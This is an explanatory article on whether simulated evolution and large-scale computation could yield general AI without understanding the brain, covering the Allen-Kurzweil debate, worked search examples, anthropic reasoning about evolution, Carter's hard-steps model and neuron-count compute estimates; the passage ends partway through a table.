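# Can simulated evolution and massive computation produce general AI without an understanding of the brain?

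## What would it mean to build general AI without understanding the brain?

General AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Researchers have argued for decades about how much its builders need to know about the human brain. Some say very little, because natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, so a computer search with enough computation might produce general AI too. Others answer that such a search would require more computation than anyone could obtain, or that engineers will not build intelligence until scientists can explain the brain. Both camps cite flight, because people built aircraft before they fully understood birds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* works out this comparison in detail.

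Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "understanding" and "search". For example, in an exchange from October 2011, the two sides answered each other directly but still meant different things by these words.

### Allen and Greaves's argument

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass all human capabilities and the future would become impossible to predict. He derived the date from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. In their reply, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day. In extracts reprinted in Al Fin's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they objected that faster hardware is not enough, because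 advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a summary from a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, or a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain that they create from scratch.
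3. The scientific understanding is unlikely to arrive by 2045.
4. Duplication is unlikely by 2045.
5. Creation from scratch is unlikely by 2045.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

The best-known part of the essay supports the third premise. Allen and Greaves argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. They called this the complexity brake. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes at length the passage in which they contrasted the brain with a computer. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and the environment have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, so the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it. They added that breakthroughs do not come on schedule, and their examples included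 long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after repeated activity) and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to reorganise itself).

Kling thought the brake applied to cancer research and macroeconomics as well. One of his readers objected that the world also looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had exposed complexity nobody knew was there.

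Christof Koch, chief science officer of Allen's brain institute, estimated that working through all the possible interactions among the roughly 2 million neurons of the visual cortex would take on the order of 10 million years, even with computers improving at the pace of Moore's law (a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years). His calculation, which Ashutosh Jogalekar retells in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, uses the Bell number, the number of ways to divide a set of objects into groups. This number grows quickly, from 5 for three objects to 115,975 for ten.

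That is a worst case, since it assumes that every possible grouping must be examined. Koch suggested a way around this. Electronic circuits consist of modules, and an engineer can study the connections between modules without tracing every part. If ten components form two sealed modules of five, there are 52 ways to group the components inside each module and 2 ways to group the modules, instead of 115,975 ways to group all ten components. Jogalekar thought the brain was likely modular, but he found it far from clear where one module ends and noted that the boundaries might shift from moment to moment.

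Allen and Greaves argued that good scans would not be enough to duplicate a brain. A modeller would also need to know how the scanned parts behave, and little of that knowledge exists. Similarly, they wrote in a passage reproduced in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a full diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

Allen and Greaves gave the least attention to creating the software from scratch. They judged that AI research was far from the goal, that it was not improving exponentially, and that the complexity brake would slow it too. These judgments were about the field as it stood in 2011, and the argument fails if even one of the three ways of getting the software works in time. Elsewhere in the essay, in an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they made the stronger claim that people cannot create the software at all without "a scientifically deep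 understanding of cognition". If that claim is right, nobody could build an equivalent from scratch without such an understanding, however quickly AI research moved.

AI Impacts considered the essay's claims about speed the controversial ones and found that the essay gave too little support for them. It commented that nobody can tell from a qualitative description of slow progress whether a field will reach a given point by a given year. That would require comparable measures of accomplishment in brain science and AI.

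### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine on 19 October with *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil then defended his law by comparing technological progress to a gas. The laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a whole gas very well, even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. Similarly, he argued, the overall trend in price and performance is regular even though individual projects are unpredictable. He answered the remark that such laws "work until they don't" by saying that Allen had confused one technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, but as they neared that limit, research pressure grew to find a replacement.

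Kurzweil answered the complexity brake with an argument about information. He wrote that if every circuit in the brain had its own design, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. That figure can be reconstructed from the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Naming the target of one connection among some 86 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, or a little under 5 bytes, so naming all the targets would take more than 450 trillion bytes. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on Skepticblog, reports that Kurzweil put the genome's content after compression at about 50 million bytes, which is too small to hold such a design by a factor of roughly ten million.

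He estimated the compressed size at 23 million bytes in an earlier essay, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, and at 30 to 100 million in the 2005 book, part of which *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints. The difference hardly affects the argument.

Kurzweil explains the gap by repetition. By his count, the cortex has on the order of a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, and the cerebellum has billions of repeated patterns of neurons. In the Edge essay he added that the genome specifies growth processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves. Experience supplies much more information, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn from experience too.

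The Skepticblog post questioned how much anyone can infer about the brain's complexity from the size of the genome. It also noted that Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist P. Z. Myers, agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome and that researchers have to examine the brain itself. Al Fin warned against treating the cerebellum and the cerebrum as equally complex.

At the end of his reply, Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding how it processes information. He wanted researchers to learn in detail how individual types of neurons work and how functional modules connect, and then use the methods they found to guide AI. So he agreed with Allen and Greaves that knowledge of the brain was worth having, but he thought there was far less of it to collect than they did. He also remarked in passing that much of AI had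 progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

### What "understanding the brain" can mean

"Understanding the brain" can refer to three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the general principles of intelligence, which would apply to any system that learns and plans, whatever it is made of. The second is knowledge of the brain's detailed mechanisms, such as how its types of neuron respond, how connections change, and what each region computes. The third is a complete map of a brain, good enough to build a copy from. A person could have such a map without being able to explain anything on it.

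In ordinary engineering, understanding a principle is different from knowing the details of a particular device that uses it. Someone who knows that a clock counts the beats of something regular can design a quartz clock without having opened a pendulum clock. It is also possible to copy a pendulum clock from exact drawings without knowing why it keeps time.

Positions on general AI also differ over whether it requires general principles, detailed mechanisms or a map of the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. He relied on a map and rejected the need for a theory. Allen and Greaves would answer that his map cannot be run as a simulation until somebody supplies the mechanisms. Kurzweil asked for principles and for mechanisms at the level of neuron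 types and modules, but not for a blind copy of everything. People who hope to repeat evolution in a computer claim to need none of the three. A reader quoted in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* thought Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence. That objection weakens the case for a map or for detailed mechanisms, but not the case for general principles.

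The statement "we can build general AI without understanding the brain" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another. If a machine works without copying any neural mechanism, its designers may still have relied on general principles. Building a machine that works also doesn't guarantee understanding it afterwards, because a person can know exactly how a search procedure works and be unable to explain the system it produces.

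### Three kinds of brute force

Brute force means using more computation to make up for not knowing how to solve a problem. People apply the term to trying every possible program, to simulated evolution and to gradient descent on a very large network. These procedures differ enormously in how much computation they need and in what the builder has to provide. A problem small enough to work through with pencil and paper illustrates these differences.

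Suppose a system must turn the input 1 into 5 and the input 2 into 8, and its builder allows only formulas of the form output = *a* × input + *b*. The numbers *a* and *b* are the system's parameters. To score a candidate, the builder subtracts each correct output from the candidate's output, squares the two differences and adds them:

E = (*a* + *b* − 5)² + (2*a* + *b* − 8)²

A perfect candidate has an error E of zero. The answer is *a* = 3, *b* = 2, but the search procedures have to find these values from the score.

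Exhaustive search needs nothing from the builder except a test for success, but it is hopeless for anything like a brain. If the parameters *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 9, a computer can test all 100 pairs. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of candidates by ten, so a system with 1,000 parameters has 10^1000. Searching through programs is also impractical. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes of genetic design information amount to 400 million bits, and there are about 10^120,000,000 strings of that length. A machine that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36.

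**Simulated evolution.** Here a computer copies candidates with variation, scores them and keeps the better ones. The test that produces the score is the fitness function, and in this example a low error means high fitness. Start with four random candidates:

| *a* | *b* | Output for 1 (should be 5) | Output for 2 (should be 8) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 34 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
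| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

The computer discards the two with the largest errors, then copies each survivor and adds a small random change to the copy. Suppose the copy of (5, 1) becomes (4.5, 1.5) and the copy of (0, 4) becomes (−0.5, 4). Their errors are 7.25 and 27.25, so the first copy is better than its parent and the second is worse. The population again has four members, its best error has fallen from 10 to 7.25, and the cycle repeats. Because the changes were random, all the progress came from discarding the failures. Many versions also combine the parameters of two parents.

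**Gradient descent.** This procedure calculates how each parameter affects the error and adjusts all of them to reduce it. Take the best of the original candidates, (5, 1), whose outputs are too high by 1 and by 3. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each parameter:

slope for *a* = 2 × (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) = 14

slope for *b* = 2 × (1 + 3) = 8

Both slopes are positive, so both parameters should come down, and *a* should come down more. The builder picks a step size, here 0.05, and subtracts that fraction of each slope from the corresponding parameter. The new values are *a* = 5 − 0.7 = 4.3 and *b* = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the error drops from 10 to 1.45 in one step. The step moved *b* away from its correct value, 2, because the slopes describe only the area near the starting point, so later steps have to bring it back. A step size of 0.2 would have raised the error to 29.2.

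Gradient descent has stricter requirements than simulated evolution. The error has to vary smoothly with the parameters, and the computer has to be able to calculate the slopes through every operation in the system. Simulated evolution needs only a score, so it would work unchanged if the formula were hidden. But gradient descent provides a direction for every parameter at once, whether there are two, as here, or billions, as in a large neural network. That makes "brute force" an odd name for it. People who use the term are usually thinking of the size of the network and the quantity of data, which substitute for knowledge that nobody wrote down.

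### Counting computation

Computation is measured here in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The gradient step above takes 16 FLOP. Scoring a candidate takes 9, so the first evolutionary cycle takes 58, including scoring the two new copies but not generating random numbers. Later cycles take 22, because the survivors don't need to be scored again.

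FLOP measures a total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. Older sources often write FLOP/s as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one high-end AI chip, performs 10^22 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. A thousand such machines working together without losses would perform the same 10^22 FLOP in under three hours. A job a thousand times larger, at 10^25 FLOP, would take them 116 days.

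## Does human evolution show that search can produce intelligence?

More computation helps a search only if the search can reach a solution. People who expect a search for general AI to succeed usually point out that natural selection was a search of this kind and produced human beings.

### Moravec's and Chalmers's arguments

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay first written in 1976, the roboticist Moravec (1978) treated evolution and engineering as essentially the same process. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines of work. Checking every possibility soon becomes hopeless as a design gains parts, so both work in stages. A design with 20 parts and ten options for each has 10^20 arrangements. If a designer can settle it in four stages of five parts each, only 400,000 need checking, plus some overall planning.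 The result is usually less efficient than the best design, but it takes much less searching to find. Evolution likewise built amino acids into proteins, then cells, organs and animals. Moravec concluded that anything that evolved cannot be impossibly difficult to design.

He thought the case was stronger because intelligence had evolved more than once, and he compared it with flight, which birds, bats and insects all achieved before people did. He returned to the argument in later work, including a 1988 book. In the essay *Robots That Rove*, he also argued from the fossil record that intelligence seems to follow from mobility, and he recommended mobile robots as the most likely route to AI.

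*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply to another of Moravec's papers, raises an early objection that there was no guarantee the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. Evolution may show that a solution exists, but people could still be looking for it with the wrong methods.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into numbered premises. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a looser standard than general AI, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasoned as follows:

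1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

According to a post on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), written after a talk by Chalmers, the clause about defeaters made the argument trivial because anything that stopped AI could count as one. In the published article, Chalmers defined a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. If people turned out to lack the capacity to build AI, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater.

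Chalmers's second premise rests on the idea that people should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have foresight and evolution had none. He claimed only a prima facie case and listed several possible objections, including that evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He then added to both premises that evolution had worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who believes in extraordinary luck now has to reject the first premise, which he found plausible. But extraordinary luck doesn't have to break any law of nature, and the existence of humans doesn't show how much luck was involved.

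### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made luck the centre of their analysis. They noticed that people were using human evolution to support two different arguments. The argument from problem difficulty leaves open how engineers will build general AI:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution.
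3. If it was non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably complete it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

"Non-hard" means, roughly, that evolution could reliably produce human intelligence without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom accepted that evolution produced human intelligence and granted that engineers will probably do whatever is not extremely difficult. They questioned the other two premises.

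Inferring that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did requires some independent reason to be optimistic about engineers. The speed of technical progress might provide one. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during evolution. But Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to be able to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution.

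In the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman defended the step by treating evolution as an upper bound on how hard a problem is for people. Because people can plan and use theory, they have produced fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are all hard for evolution. So a problem that evolution can solve should usually be easier for people than it was for evolution. He acknowledged that this advantage may vary between problems, and that evolution has its own advantages in large populations and long stretches of time.

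The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific, because it names the method. It shares the first two premises and continues:

3. We will before long have computers fast enough to recreate, by running genetic algorithms, the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past.
4. So we will before long be able to produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

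The premise about computers is weak here. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward simulation of evolution would still be infeasible after another century of Moore's law, and they could not say how much computation a more efficient search would save.

Both arguments also depend on the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Without this premise, the argument from evolutionary algorithms is much weaker, because a computer might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets before intelligence evolved on one of them.

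### Why success on Earth is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypothetical cases. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 such planets.

Every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, whether this outcome is common or rare, because planets where intelligence did not evolve have no observers. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect.

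Shulman compared intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins evolved sonar, and it is reasonable to infer from this that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would probably live on a planet without it. The same inference is suspect for intelligence, because anyone asking how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if it rarely does.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. If every civilisation is bound to find that intelligence evolved on its planet, the finding has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and someone who thought them equally likely beforehand should still think so. But philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to calculate the probability.

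### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to explain the disagreement. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates 1,000. Each person is in a separate room, and the rooms are numbered from 1. You know all this but can't communicate with anyone else, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

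The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells people to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, meaning the group of observers they might have been. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are, so the chance was 1/100. The probability of heads is therefore

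(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

or about 99 per cent.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is an addition to SSA. It tells people to treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Before you see your room number, you should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, and the two factors cancel:

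| | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after finding it is 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Shulman's slides include a case that makes SIA more intuitive. A radio show flips a coin and calls one number from the telephone directory if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely, since a hundred calls had a better chance of reaching you than one. SIA treats being born like getting the call. Critics can reply that being born is different, because the radio show calls people who already exist.

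The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this finding provides no evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Finding other traits does provide evidence about how easily those traits evolve. If someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of inhabited planets like ours, finding that bats echolocate should lead them to favour the higher figure by 100 to 1.

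There would be about 10^1000 times as many civilisations like ours under Non-hard Intelligence as under Hard Intelligence, so SIA multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^976 to one.

SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, though. If intelligence usually appeared early, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old. If it were very common, somebody might already have colonised the Earth. SIA therefore tends to favour explanations on which civilisations are common but seldom spread, perhaps because they destroy themselves or because interstellar travel is impractical. Shulman and Bostrom report Katja Grace's argument that this could be evidence against the possibility of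 very powerful AI, which ought to be good at interstellar travel. They think other consequences of SIA might make her point moot.

SIA would settle the matter in favour of the evolutionary argument, but it also requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Some philosophers accept this implication. Those who don't, or who dislike settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, have to rely on the details of the fossil record.

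### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Selection effects guarantee that observers will find every necessary step among their own ancestors, but not that convergent evolution occurred, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) gives the rule that only steps outside our ancestral line can be argued to be probable, and suggests looking at what octopuses developed after their line split from ours.

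The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. From there octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl, returns to its lair several times, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

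Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, split from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split from the human line about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that argues elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes in tool use, number sense and empathy.

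These animals are good evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from an early nervous system to fairly flexible learning and problem-solving. If humans had turned out to be the only animals able to learn anything complicated, that would have been strong evidence that evolution did need such luck.

But there is serious doubt about whether these animals' brains could be extended. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat human players using algorithms that are hard to adapt to other tasks. An octopus may similarly solve problems with a kind of brain that could never evolve into anything like a human one. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether this is so. If it is, the ease of evolving octopuses would be little evidence of how easily humans could evolve.

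The lineages may also share some luck, because they live on the same planet and inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Eyes show how such an inheritance can matter. They evolved in many lineages and look very different in a fly, an octopus and a human, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor's nerve cells might likewise have made later intelligence possible, and that feature could have been a fluke.

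Finally, no other living species has human-level intelligence. This could be because the last stage of evolving it is hard, or because the first species to get there prevents others from following. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, raise the possibility that human-like intelligence arose several times among our close relatives and that humans drove the others, perhaps including Neanderthals, to extinction. They also point out that nearly every ability that seems necessary for technology exists to a lesser degree in some other species. According to *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris goes further and argues that evolution is so convergent that human-like intelligence was probable.

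Shulman thought the animal evidence left three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor, there may be a hard step between crows and people, or the ancestor may have been lucky to evolve a nervous system that was easy to extend. Either of the last two would make the task harder for engineers, who would have to make the same lucky discovery themselves.

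### The timing of hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that human evolution took about as long, within a factor of about two, as the Sun's stable lifetime, although biology and the physics of stars seem unrelated. Humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years.

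Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the unknown time that intelligence would typically need to evolve. If that time were much shorter, people should have appeared when Earth was much younger. It would be odd if the two times matched by coincidence. So he thought the typical time was probably much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Intelligence would then never appear on most planets, and where it did, it would have to appear before the star died.

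Carter proposed that the evolution of intelligence depends on one or more hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) explains the idea with dice. Two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws, but they are a hard step if there is time for only a dozen.

The model makes a prediction about dates. Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T, and *n* hard steps have to happen in order. Once the previous step is complete, step *i* has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time, and λᵢT is much less than 1. The probability density for the steps happening at the times t₁, t₂, … tₙ is

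λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂−t₁)) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ−tₙ₋₁))

Since each λᵢT is tiny, every exponential is close to 1, and the density is close to λ₁λ₂…λₙ whatever the times are. Adding this up over all the ordered sets of times within T gives the chance of completing the steps, λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. Dividing the density by this chance gives the distribution of dates on the successful planets. The λs cancel, leaving n!/Tⁿ.

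That is the distribution produced by dropping *n* points at random on a line of length T and numbering them from left to right. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces. To see how long the pieces are on average, drop *n* + 1 points at random on a circle of circumference T, then cut the circle open at one of them. The result is the same line with *n* random points on it, and no arc of the circle differs in any systematic way from the others. The pieces therefore have the same average length:

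expected spacing = T/(n + 1)

Step *r* arrives on average at rT/(n + 1), and an average of T/(n + 1) remains after the last step.

Because the λs cancel, a successful planet's dates contain almost no information about how hard its hard steps were. Hanson (1998) developed this result in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, and Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In a sample run that succeeded, the three hardest took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Nobody could tell from these times which lock was which, and even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long in a successful run.

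With T at 10 billion years, one hard step would put humans at 5 billion years on average and two would put them at 6.7 billion, which is why Carter originally proposed one or two. But later climate research suggested that the warming Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable in only about another billion years. In 2007 he therefore reduced T to about 6 billion years, raised his estimate to somewhere between four and eight steps, and took six as perhaps the best fit. The expected spacing is then 6/7, or 0.86 billion years. The expected dates below come from the formula, and the other dates from Carter's list of candidates, assuming that the Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago:

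| Candidate step | Expected age of the Earth (billion years) | Approximate actual age (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.9 | too early to date |
| Photosynthetic bacteria | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Cells with nuclei | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Sexual reproduction | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Large animals | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Humans | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The expected dates have standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.1 billion years, so all five dated steps fall within one standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many histories would fit with so much scatter and Carter chose the candidate steps after seeing the record. He also warned against taking the exact number of steps too seriously.

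The model is more useful for ruling out large numbers of hard steps. The chance that all *n* of them are complete by time t, given that they are complete by T, is (t/T)ⁿ. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, t/T is about 4.5/5.6. With seven steps, about 22 per cent of successful planets would have completed them as early as Earth did, close to the 21 per cent that Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson. With 20 steps the figure is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is less than one in a billion. So evolution cannot plausibly have depended on hundreds of hard steps in sequence.

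Hard steps are also unlikely to be bunched near the end. If there were seven and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that at most one hard step has occurred since that split. Shulman thought the same was probably true of the period since the first primates.

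### Disputes over the hard-steps model

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian statistics to Carter's argument in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. According to Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, they used the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They chose priors meant to assume as little as possible about how long each transition takes, and found that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

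The "many orders of magnitude" deserve some caution, because we can hardly distinguish a very hard step from an absurdly hard one from the dates. Any estimate of how hard the steps were must therefore come largely from the prior. In the part of the abstract that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would change given exceptionally conservative priors, further instances of the transitions, or another explanation of why the transitions took so long.

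Mills and colleagues accept that the usual candidates are spaced fairly evenly, an average of 0.84 billion years apart, but they doubt that an event that happened only once must have been improbable. Other instances may have died out without leaving fossils. Three known species of the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures independently of plants and algae, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know. A successful innovation can also prevent repeats by occupying the niche or by destroying the conditions that made it possible, as photosynthesis did by adding oxygen to the air.

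They also explain the delay without appealing to luck. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. On this view, intelligence came late because Earth was unsuitable for it for the first 91 per cent of the planet's history. If the period suitable for humans began only then and has a billion years left, humans arrived less than a third of the way through it, and the coincidence that puzzled Carter largely disappears.

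Carter had answered this objection in 2007, arguing that biological evolution produced the oxygen, so its arrival could be one of the hard steps or a consequence of one. Mills and colleagues argue that oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis existed. They concede that otherwise a version of the model with geological hard steps would survive, and they do not claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, evolution may well have been non-hard, and the delay matters little to engineers, who do not need to wait for oxygen.

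In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall examine another possible cause of delay, catastrophes that undo completed steps, and add evolutionary dead ends to Carter's model. Shulman and Bostrom had worried about dead ends for a different reason. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear usually cannot be extended and keeps better kinds from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but the dates of evolutionary steps on the few successful planets would give no evidence of that rarity.

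### What this implies for general AI

Even if hard steps exist, the only ones that matter to someone building general AI are those in the evolution of nervous systems and brains, since an engineer already has computers and does not need to invent the cell or sexual reproduction. The evidence about these steps is fairly encouraging, because complex learning evolved several times after the first nervous systems, and the timing leaves little room for many hard steps in recent evolution. But a single hard step could be arbitrarily improbable, and it could lie in the origin of neurons or between apes and humans.

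Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats this judgment in its review of the field. SIA very strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. SSA supports it perhaps moderately, because the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and each one ruled out should make people somewhat more confident that general AI is feasible. But under SSA, the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

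## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, repeating its evolution would take an enormous amount of computation. Two well-known estimates add up the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the history of life, on the assumption that a simulation would have to do as much.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom first exclude the evolution of cell chemistry, which may have accounted for a large part of all the selection that ever took place, because an engineer with a computer can skip it. If the discoveries that matter for AI are in the structure of nervous systems, only about the last billion years of evolution count. This also excludes most organisms, since the world contains some 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) but only about 10^19 insects.

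They count neurons instead of animals because of the fitness function, which is usually the most expensive part of simulated evolution. To score an artificial brain, a computer would plausibly have to simulate how it develops, learns and thinks, and a bigger brain costs more to simulate. The estimate then goes as follows:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
2. Give each of them 10^5 neurons, as in a fruit fly. This is deliberately high. Honeybees have nearly a million, but most small insects may have only a few thousand.
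3. That makes 10^24 insect neurons.
4. Multiply by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and so on, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.
5. To replay a billion years in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. In every second it must cover 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neuron-seconds (one neuron-second is one neuron working for one second).
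6. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second.

The last number is by far the most uncertain, because it depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour the simulation has to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom give a cost for four levels of detail. The third column below applies step 6 to each, and the fourth multiplies the result by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year to get a total:

| Neuron model | FLOP per neuron per second | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
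|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
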